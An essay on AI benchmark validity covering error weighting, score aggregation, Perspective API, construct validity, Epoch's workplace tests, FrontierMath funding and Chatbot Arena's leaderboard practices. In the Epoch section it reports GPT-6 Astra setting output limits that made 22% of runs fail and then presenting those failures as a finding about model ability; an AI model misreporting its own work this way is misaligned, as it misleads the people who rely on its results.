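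The choice between these metrics depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed illness does k, the first model's mistakes do 10k units of harm and the second's do k + 50, so the second model is better whenever k is more than about 5.6. Ranking by accuracy treats both mistakes as equally bad, which sets k at 1. The right k might be in the hundreds for a deadly disease with a cheap follow-up test, but below 5 for a mild condition that doctors can confirm only by a risky operation. A high k favours patients who are ill, while a low k favours the hospital's budget and healthy patients, who are spared needless worry.

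Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. Evidence rarely rules out every error, so whoever accepts a result has to decide which errors are tolerable, and that is a moral question when the errors hurt people. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that values should influence how much evidence a benchmark's users demand, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. Testers should publish the raw counts, here 9 found, 1 missed and 50 false alarms, so that each hospital can apply its own value of k. That would solve much of the problem, but a public leaderboard has to put one model first, which requires a single rule for everyone. Somebody also had to decide who counted as ill, and in borderline cases that decision involves the same weighing of errors.

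### Combining the scores

Suppose model A scores 90 in English and 40 in Swahili, while model B scores 80 and 70. On a test that is 90% English, A wins by 85 to 79. With equal weights, B wins by 75 to 65. They tie when English makes up three-quarters of the test. Weighting by the number of items gives the most influence to whatever was easiest to collect, though it looks neutral because nobody has to argue for it. Branford and Kraft cite experiments in which an average over unevenly represented topics hid weaknesses in the smaller ones.

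Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. If models range from 20 to 90 on one task and from 70 to 75 on another, the first task will largely decide the ranking by average score. Some benchmarks, including HELM, therefore rank models by wins instead, giving a model a point each time it beats another model on a task. Under this method, adding weak models can change the order of the best ones.

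When a benchmark ranks models by counting their pairwise wins across tasks, whoever decides which models to list can affect which one comes first. For example, three models might rank A, B, C on three tasks and B, C, A on two others. A beats both rivals on three tasks, which gives it 6 wins. B beats C on all five tasks and A on two, so it comes first with 7. If C is removed, A comes first with three wins to B's two, although neither model has changed.

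The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that voting systems cannot entirely avoid such problems. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Their version concerns methods that use only the order of the models on each task, with at least three tasks and three models. No such method can satisfy all of these conditions:

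- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the orders on the separate tasks.
- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, and not on any third model.

Counting wins breaks the last condition. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging scores, because averaging uses more than the models' order on each task, and adding model C cannot change the averages of A and B. But tasks with a wide spread of scores count for more in the average.

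Zhang and Hardt then measured how much real rankings could change. For 11 benchmarks that count wins, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models that would change their order most if included. On more than half of these benchmarks, some model could move by at least half the length of the ranking. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers on each task with random ones. This keeps the order of the models on that task but shrinks the gaps between them, so the task counts for less in the average. The more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96 on one measure of change.

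These are worst cases the researchers searched for, so an ordinary update to a leaderboard would usually have a smaller effect. Scrambling the answers is arguably not an irrelevant change, since it alters the weights, but this is much the same problem as with English and Swahili. When tasks rank models differently, the weights determine the winner, and a benchmark can avoid this only if its tasks all measure nearly the same thing. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found substantial differences between model rankings on different MMLU subjects, so a model's overall rank depends partly on which subjects the benchmark's makers included.

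Disagreement between metrics causes trouble of the same kind. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, compared language models by accuracy, speed and length of answer, using HELM's results on MMLU. On formal logic, three of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Accuracy (higher is better) | Time in seconds (lower is better) | Length in bytes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
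| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so comparing models by which wins on most metrics yields no best model. The team searched through different models and metrics and found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. When it averaged each model's ranks in world history, adding Llama 2, the least accurate of 16 models, moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it.

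Gordienko and colleagues are nevertheless more optimistic than Zhang and Hardt. Arrow's theorem requires a method that works for every possible pattern of rankings, and real metrics may never produce the patterns that cause problems. For instance, the models may fit on a single line, such as from small and fast to large and accurate, with each metric ranking models lower the further they are from its highest-ranked point on the line. Ranking each pair of models by the majority of metrics then gives a consistent order. This held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics the team examined. Benchmark makers can run the same check before publishing a ranking. If it fails, they would do better to publish the separate scores and let readers choose.

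### The test conditions

Claims that a model has outperformed people depend heavily on how each was tested. Doctors reading X-rays often have to answer yes or no, while a diagnostic model gives a degree of certainty and the tester chooses the cutoff for a positive result. Moving the cutoff trades missed illnesses against false alarms, so it can change whether the model or the doctors score better. LaCroix and Luccioni describe attempts to make such comparisons fairer, for example by limiting how long a program is exposed to a picture or by giving people a shorter list of labels. They also note that image classifiers usually cannot answer "I don't know", as a careful doctor sometimes would.

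Comparisons between models raise a similar question about resources. Testers can take each model as it is, or try to allow for differences in computing power and tuning effort. Taking models as they are favours the methods that already have the most money and researchers behind them. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li don't say which approach is correct. Testing models as they are suits buyers, but a funder looking for a neglected method would learn more from a comparison on equal budgets.

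### Perspective API

In research on toxic language, Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, made many of these decisions for everyone else. In 2017 it launched Perspective API, which scored short texts for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The service was free, fast and eventually available in 18 languages. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Eighteen were critiques. Of the others, 83 evaluated it as a detector of toxic language, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data for language models and 61 used it to evaluate the models.

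Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its instructions to labellers were looser, since a comment had to meet only one half of that definition. It is also doubtful that toxic comments make people leave. In one experiment, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds led them to spend less time there, so some readers evidently stay for the toxic material. Jigsaw's tool also scored a text without knowing who wrote it or to whom, although the same slur can be an attack from a stranger or a joke between friends. The tool read only the first 501 characters, a limit its documentation did not mention.

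Hartmann and colleagues list many resulting errors. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Other researchers found that the tool flagged African-American English too often, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reported that it wrongly rated German as more toxic, a serious problem for the many studies that used it to compare countries. Outsiders could measure these differences but could not explain them, because Jigsaw did not publish who the labellers were.

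The score was also easy to misread. A score of 0.7 did not mean that 70% of readers would object, because Jigsaw had adjusted the scores to an artificial mix of half toxic and half harmless comments. Researchers typically picked a cut-off, often without reporting it, and called everything above it toxic. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that a replacement should report how much people agree about a text, so that disputed cases are visible.

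Jigsaw also retrained the model without always announcing it. It had good reason to do so, because slurs and coded language change, but old and new results were no longer comparable. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) warned that such changes could seriously harm reproducibility. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, and the order of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity ranking changed.

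Developers often used Perspective to remove toxic text before training a model, and evaluators then used it to grade what the model wrote. If Perspective wrongly removed text in a dialect, the model would learn less of that dialect, but the grading would not reveal the loss. This mechanism is plausible, though Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for it is mostly qualitative. They also point out that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors. Perspective outperformed academic models at detecting hate speech in realistic tests, although all of them did badly. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to rerun the old measurements. The team has saved scores for 5.9 million texts as a record.

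### Is a metric neutral once its purpose is stated?

A defender of benchmarks can accept most of this and still argue that a metric is neutral once its makers have said what it is for. If a hospital decides that a missed illness is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the first model in the medical example has a weighted error total of 200 and the second has 70. The second is better for that hospital, regardless of anyone's politics. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li largely agree. They think ethical values should guide the choice of tasks and standards, but researchers should then judge the results only by epistemic values.

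The objection is correct about the arithmetic, but most stated purposes are too vague for it to apply. "Detect illness" is compatible with a k of 2 or of 50, which rank different models first. "Measure the understanding of language" leaves open how much Swahili should count. People disagree about which comments are toxic, so a researcher who sets out to count toxic comments has not yet specified which ones to count.

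People also use benchmarks for purposes their makers never stated. Some political scientists used Perspective's toxicity score to measure incivility. When researchers compared the tool with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score was at most 0.33 out of 1 at any cut-off. Jigsaw could fairly reply that it had never offered a measure of political incivility, but even if a metric is neutral for its original purpose, that is little help to someone who relies on it for another.

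## Do benchmarks measure what their names claim?

The political scientists who used Perspective's toxicity score to measure incivility faced a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the abstract quality that people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea because they couldn't directly check many of their tests. An employer can check a typing test by counting the words a new typist produces at work, but nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly to compare it with a questionnaire score.

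In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called an unobservable quality of this kind a construct. They argued that researchers can check a measure of a construct only through a theory that links the construct to things they can observe. A theory of anxiety might predict that scores on an anxiety questionnaire rise before surgery and fall after treatment. If they do, the result supports both the theory and the questionnaire. If they don't, the theory, the questionnaire or the experiment could be at fault, and researchers need further evidence to find out which. Validity therefore depends on accumulated evidence and is a matter of degree.

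"Reasoning", "understanding" and "safety" are constructs too. A benchmark named after one of them needs some argument that connects the name to the score.

### From "mathematical reasoning" to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from political science that divides measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including the observable signs that count as evidence. The measurement instrument is the procedure for detecting those signs, such as a set of questions and a scoring rule. The measurements are the numbers this procedure produces.

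Mathematical reasoning is one of their examples. As a background concept, it covers a child explaining why a method works, a shopkeeper adding up a bill and a mathematician searching for a proof. Education researchers disagree about what it means, and benchmark makers start from different ideas of it. The MATH paper, which introduced a set of competition problems, refers to "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath's makers had contributions to mathematical research in mind.

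Systematising a concept requires somebody to choose what counts as a sign of it. The signs of good reasoning could be correct final answers, correct steps or an absence of needless steps. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, relies on final answers. OpenAI described it as useful for studying "informal reasoning ability" and attributed its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Relying on final answers assumes that a model which reaches the right answer has reasoned its way there.

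The test itself adds more assumptions. A typical problem might be to work out how many rolls a baker has left after filling six boxes with twelve rolls each and selling fifty. The scoring rule credits only the final answer, 22, so a model that makes two errors that cancel out gets full marks. The problem also tests reading and arithmetic along with reasoning. Suppose a model understands 90% of the problems, reasons correctly through 90% of those, and gets the arithmetic right in 90% of the remainder. It scores about 73%. With a calculator it would score 81%, although its reasoning would be no better. GSM8K's creators saw this problem and gave their model a calculator, but other testers might not.

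Treating the final measurement as evidence of reasoning also assumes that the model had not seen the problems before. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) cites a study in which models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination. Wallach and colleagues cite another in which scores on mathematical tasks rose with the frequency of particular numbers in the training data, although that frequency should not matter to a system that reasons about quantities.

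Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they are less confident in it as a measure of logical reasoning. A score can therefore be good evidence for a narrow claim without being good evidence for a broader one.

Wallach and colleagues think most benchmark makers jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two tests of stereotyping in language models, relied on paid online workers who had only a loose definition of a stereotype and had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted. An explicit definition would have settled this and given people who cannot read scoring code something to criticise. In a worked example about demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues imagine a reviewer pointing out that the definition omits the habit of calling disabled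 people "inspirational".

### What counts as evidence of validity

Wallach and colleagues list several kinds of evidence of validity. Face validity means only that the test looks reasonable. Content validity means that the test covers the important parts of the concept. GSM8K would lack this as a test of mathematics in general, since it contains no geometry or proofs. Predictive validity means that the scores predict something outside the test, such as whether a model gives pupils correct help with their homework.

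A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other good tests of the same quality, and discriminant validity if they do not agree too closely with those from tests of different qualities. Discriminant validity is harder to show for AI benchmarks because larger and newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a mathematics test and a history test may rank a group of models in much the same order. In that case, agreement between two mathematics tests is weak evidence that either measures mathematics in particular. A researcher could get better evidence from models that are good at one subject and bad at the other.

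The psychologist Samuel Messick added consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a test. On his view, a mathematics benchmark that led schools to buy unsuitable tutoring software would be less valid as a result. Others hold that a test is valid if the quality it is meant to measure causes the scores, however people use them. The narrower view is more convenient for studying benchmarks as sociotechnical artefacts, because it allows that an accurate test can do harm. But Messick was right that anyone who publishes a test has to consider both what it measures and the effects of using it.

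### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often the makers of language model benchmarks provide such evidence. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for "benchmark" along with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. The search covered 2018 to 2024 for the three machine learning conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the three on language research.

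GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, then screened out papers that did not concern the abilities of language models, did not present a benchmark with results, or needed audio or video. Its F1 score was 84% on a sample of 50 papers that people had also sorted. Twenty-nine expert reviewers kept 445 of the 522 remaining papers, rejecting any that the model should have excluded and any that merely repackaged older benchmarks.

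One reviewer read each paper and answered a set of questions about the quality its benchmark was meant to measure, the task, the metric and the claims. A second reviewer sorted these answers into categories. 46 papers went through the process twice. Agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the percentages are approximate.

About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Among those that did, the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Bean and colleagues also give 47.8% as a share of all the benchmarks, and their appendix counts 225 contested concepts, 203 widely agreed ones and 27 with no definition. The contested share is about half on any of these counts.

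Another 46.6% of the papers gave no evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 84% compared models without any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty. On a test with 500 questions, a model that scores 70% has a margin of error of about four points either way. A two-point lead over another model could easily be luck, although comparing the two models question by question can narrow the margin.

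Benchmark designers often chose items for convenience. About 12% of the benchmarks used only data that happened to be available, and another 27% used some data of this kind. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on AIME would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

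According to the appendix, only 23 papers compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, as someone might compare a model's score on a medical exam with its usefulness to doctors. The reviewers report that 31.2% of the papers included such a comparison, but this figure consists mostly of 119 benchmarks that they considered realistic in themselves.

The reviewers judged that the claims in 435 papers fit the scope of each paper's own definition, and found a mismatch in only 18. If the reviewers were right, researchers who build benchmarks seldom exaggerate what their tests measure. Exaggeration more likely comes later, when companies and journalists repeat a benchmark's name without its definition.

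The review mainly measures what papers report, and a benchmark can be valid without its makers arguing for it, or invalid even when they do. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference, including some that developers advertise most. The review therefore gives good reason to think that validity is widely neglected, but a buyer cannot use it to decide which benchmarks in a product announcement to ignore. Bean and colleagues also turned their findings into a checklist for new benchmarks.

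### Can a test measure general ability?

Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can measure general ability, however carefully its makers choose the items. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. After walking through rooms with increasingly odd themes, he finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

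"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" mainly criticises ImageNet and GLUE, which researchers had treated as measures of progress towards general visual and language understanding. Any dataset is finite, and particular people make it at a particular time for their own reasons, so it cannot capture an ability that has no such limits. No list of all visual or linguistic tasks exists from which to draw a fair sample, so researchers treat the makers' selection as if it represented them all. They then report a higher score as progress towards general intelligence, when it shows progress on the selected tasks.

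A finite test can estimate performance on a much larger set of tasks if those tasks can be sampled at random. A poll of 1,000 voters can estimate the views of millions because pollsters know who the voters are and can choose among them at random. In the same way, a company could test a model on a random sample of the repair jobs its programmers handled last year and estimate how many of all those jobs the model could do. Raji and colleagues' argument does not apply to such a test, but it does apply when nobody can say which tasks belong to the population, as with "general language understanding".

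The argument also allows negative conclusions. One well-made test is enough to show that a model lacks general visual understanding, for example if the model cannot count the objects in a simple picture. Comparisons are still possible too, since one model can do better than another on the same limited test.

The best reply to Raji and colleagues is that a test can measure general ability without including every task. Psychologists who believe in g claim only that a modest number of mental tasks can reveal the common factor. Bean and colleagues note that researchers are now looking for similar factors in the scores of language models. This is a reasonable programme and it could succeed. But a factor found in today's benchmark scores only summarises those scores until it predicts how models perform on tasks that the researchers did not choose. Training could also break the correlation between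 tasks, because developers can improve a model on the tested tasks without improving it on others.

### What a score allows people to conclude

Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka offer a way to sort good conclusions from bad ones in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. A measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A:

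M and A together imply I.

Anyone who draws the inference has to state the assumptions, look for evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence is weak. They describe five inferences, which need more assumptions as they become more ambitious:

| Inference | Conclusion about a model | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It would score about the same on new items from the same source | The items are independent of the model, randomly drawn and numerous enough |
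| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other tests of the task | Results hold up across datasets, and other metrics give compatible results |
| Conceptualisation | It is this good at the task itself | The items and the metric capture what the task involves |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | The models tried are varied, the data are plentiful and nothing relevant is missing |
| Decision | People should use it for a certain purpose | The rule for using it reflects the real costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and does no wider damage |

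Between 2010 and 2015, the best error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. The contest had roughly 100 test images in each category, enough to give reliable estimates for similar pictures. But models did worse on a rebuilt version of the test set. Since the absolute figures do not carry over even to a close copy, they are not a reliable measure of how well computers recognise what is in photographs in general.

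The inference from success in the contest to skill at image classification is weaker still. Each picture had only one official label, although about a fifth of the pictures could reasonably have had several. To allow for this, the contest counted an answer as correct if any of the model's five guesses matched the label. A model could therefore get full credit for a picture of a miniature schnauzer by guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", while another could get none after naming two other breeds of schnauzer, along with a mailbox and a street sign that were also in the picture.

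The rankings changed much less than the scores on the rebuilt test set. Another study tested 16 ImageNet-trained models on other image collections and also found almost the same ranking. If a new set of pictures is harder and lowers every model's accuracy by about twelve points, the old scores no longer predict how many photographs a model will misclassify, but they still show which model is better.

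The strongest defence of benchmarks against the charge that they lack construct validity is that they let researchers compare systems. A researcher choosing between two network designs needs to know which one sorts pictures better, which doesn't require a theory of vision or a measure of "visual understanding". The early DARPA speech tests were useful for the same reason.

The defence has limits. When experts allowed several correct labels for each ImageNet picture, the gains from one model to the next shrank, so the ranking may be right even if the gaps between models are misleading. Rankings can also fail to carry over when models have different strengths. And some people need the absolute figure. A hospital wants to know how many tumours a system will miss, not just that every rival would miss more. Wallach and colleagues considered the objection that current evaluations are flawed but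 "kind of work", and replied that this is no longer sufficient when people deploy the systems in more and more settings. Both sides are right about different uses, since a test can be good enough to guide a researcher but not to approve a product.

Poor scores also need interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers used a long-running survey of more than 4,200 American families to predict how children's lives would turn out at 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 models scored 0.23 for whether a family faced material hardship and 0.19 for the teenager's school grades. These results alone don't show that people's lives are unpredictable, because larger samples or facts that the survey never recorded might have led to better predictions.

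### Benchmark scores and an employer's standards

Inferring usefulness at work from a general index of AI capability, which combines benchmark scores, is particularly ambitious. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes one such index and has also tried to find out whether AI could do its own employees' jobs. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026), none of six models, including the two that led the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its own staff.

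Epoch had run a similar exercise in October with earlier models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would get, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

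In that round Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, which means that their work satisfied 65% of the items on the grading list, not that they could do 65% of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that the models may have earned their marks on the easier items, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Astra mistook a fault in its test for a lack of ability in the models it was testing, which is an error of construct validity.

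The two models that tied in October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had different strengths on the benchmarks behind the index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra ahead on the overall index by 166 to 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The ranking can therefore change for an employer whose work resembles one part of the index more than another.

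Epoch's results are nevertheless weak evidence about work in general. In October there were only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, so chance matters a great deal. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, a tie would be compatible with a true gap of about 15 points in either direction. The tasks come from one research organisation, which also sets the standard. Grading by hand allows judgements that no automatic metric could make, but graders at another company might weigh a cluttered chart or a dull research idea differently. A tie between the two leaders also cannot show how well the index predicts performance across all models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, generally trail on benchmarks, and in October they struggled even with well-defined tasks. Large differences in benchmark scores may therefore still be informative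 where small ones are not.

The selection of tasks also pushes the scores down. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first attempt. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average score will understate how much of Epoch's work models have taken over. But the chart task was still useful to Epoch. It tested a model on the charts Epoch needed, and the results were good enough by Epoch's own standard that it now partly automates that step, a decision the general index could not have justified.

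## Who makes the influential benchmarks, and who controls them?

Epoch could hold AI models to its own standard because it wrote the tasks and graded the work itself. Most researchers and buyers rely on tests that someone else made. The makers of a widely used test choose its items, labels and metric for everyone who uses it, so it matters how many makers there are and what their interests are.

### Twelve institutions

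Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, made the first count of dataset use across the whole field. They used Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine learning papers and datasets. Facebook researchers created the catalogue, and volunteers added most of its contents. For 133 tasks, such as sentiment analysis and face recognition, the study measured how evenly researchers spread their work over the available datasets between 2015 and 2020.

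Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If researchers on a task use n datasets, and dataset i appears xᵢ times, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

The coefficient is 0 when researchers use all the datasets equally and close to 1 when they use one almost exclusively. The formula gives values that are too low when the number of datasets, n, is small, so the team multiplied the result by n/(n − 1). Suppose a task has four datasets, one used 70 times and the others 10 times each. The differences add up to 360 and the divisor is 800, which gives 0.45, or 0.60 after the correction. The median task in 2020 also had a coefficient of 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the team estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though by less in language research.

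Researchers also often used datasets made for other tasks. In the median task, these accounted for 57.8% of dataset use. The median was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in language research. Only about 7.5% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for it. Researchers were still making datasets for their own tasks, and these made up 62.5% of the distinct datasets in the median task, but they were used less.

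The team traced the origins of datasets across 43,140 uses in 26,535 papers. Twelve elite institutions, mostly Western, introduced the datasets in more than half of these uses. The team credited each dataset to its last author's institution, which is a crude rule for datasets made by several institutions. The team also saw good reasons for some concentration. Researchers need a shared test to compare methods, and few institutions can afford to build a large dataset or can get access to medical records or self-driving car logs.

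*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) looked at 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. Only about half had results from three or more dates. The most popular 10% of language datasets and 5% of vision datasets each appeared in as many papers as all the others in their field combined. Part of this concentration comes from age, because older datasets have had longer to collect users. Among datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the top 22% in language and 21% in vision appeared in as many papers as the rest. Ott and colleagues also relied on Papers With Code, so any gaps in that catalogue would affect both studies.

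### Newer counts from the language model period

Both studies mostly describe a time when researchers trained a separate model for each task. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, studied 134 openly published benchmarks for language models. They scored each benchmark's influence by its citations and, with less weight, by how many people had starred its code on GitHub, then divided the score among the authors' institutions. Of 424 institutions, the top three held nearly half of the total, and the first alone held 31%. By comparison, the most prolific maker of models had produced 17% of the models in their sample. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of the benchmarks. Concentration may have fallen slightly over the years, but the change was too small to tell from chance.

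These figures are rough. The team used a language model to identify each author's employer, and it may well give a famous institution when it lacks the correct answer. The team also reports a Gini coefficient of 0.89 in the main text but starts from 0.675 in a check on the same measure of influence.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted the benchmarks that companies advertise. Eleven developers announced 139 models in 2025 and highlighted 231 benchmarks between them. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, but the fifteenth most common appeared in only 16%.

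This still fits the older pattern of a few shared tests and many rarely used ones, except that each developer now picks its own set of the less common ones. A company that can choose among hundreds of tests has a lot of control over how good its model looks, even if it made none of them. Developers also decide what to call a test. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way, and others listed it under headings such as "reasoning".

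Companies have also become the main makers of benchmarks. Across the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%, and among those highlighted by Western developers, industry's share was 64.5%. These figures count people, so one company paper with many authors can outweigh several academic papers with few. AIME, the most popular test in 2025, came from neither group and is a competition for American high school students.

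### FrontierMath

OpenAI gained considerable control over FrontierMath without writing the questions. After an investor, Nat Friedman, paid for a pilot, Epoch AI approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owned the problems and could see them and their solutions, except that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems with anyone else or publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement.

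Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but received it only in time for 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 solved just over 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. That day a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but Epoch did not yet explain who owned the problems or could see the answers.

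A contractor using the name Meemi made the complaint public in January 2025, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email to keep the test secret, but OpenAI, whose models it would test, had a copy. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch "should have negotiated harder". He added that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score, but The Decoder quoted him as saying that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems, which were still in preparation.

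Epoch then published the terms and accepted part of the blame. Its contract had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it had told only some of them. It promised to tell all future contributors about funding and access before they started, and to disclose both publicly. Its results page now carries a notice about OpenAI's role. When Epoch tested the o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This was a different version from December's, so the gap between the scores does not show that the first was false.

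By 2026 Epoch could check for memorised answers. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the main set, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight of the hardest problems at least once, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on the hardest tier is also evidence against memorisation, because no model could score that high without solving nearly all the held-out problems.

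OpenAI's models therefore don't seem to have memorised the solutions. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out another advantage, which the comparison cannot detect. A company with its own copy of a test can run it on many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. Its rivals have to wait for Epoch to test a finished model, and the result is much less help in deciding what to try next.

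### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A user asks a question, two unnamed models answer, and the user picks the better answer. The operator turns the votes into ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues argued that a few large companies had an unfair advantage. The leaderboard's operator let them test many unreleased model variants privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 variants leading up to the release of Llama 4.

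Picking the highest-scoring of many variants raises a provider's rank even if the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 identical variants each receive a rating with a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will, on average, be about 20 points above the variants' true rating. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of votes against the lower-rated model, and it can move a model up several places when the leaders are close together. In practice the variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is real, and the part due to luck shrinks as people vote on the released model.

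Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%. A company can use these conversations to train a model on the sort of questions that Arena's users ask. In the team's experiment, adding such data improved results on similar questions by up to 112% in relative terms.

The operator disputed several of the figures. It said that every provider was free to submit models, so those that chose to submit fewer had not been treated unfairly, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use. It did agree to change how it chose which models to show users. The reply is reasonable about access, but letting every company publish only the best of its attempts still favours those that can afford many. The operator could have solved much of this problem by publishing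 the number of variants tested for each score, without naming them.

In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for its Llama 4 Maverick model, but it had entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that developers could not download. The leaderboard's operator said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expected providers to, and changed the policy. The released model came 32nd when the operator tested it. More votes could not have corrected the original ranking, because people were voting on a different model from the one Meta released.

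### Who pays for tests

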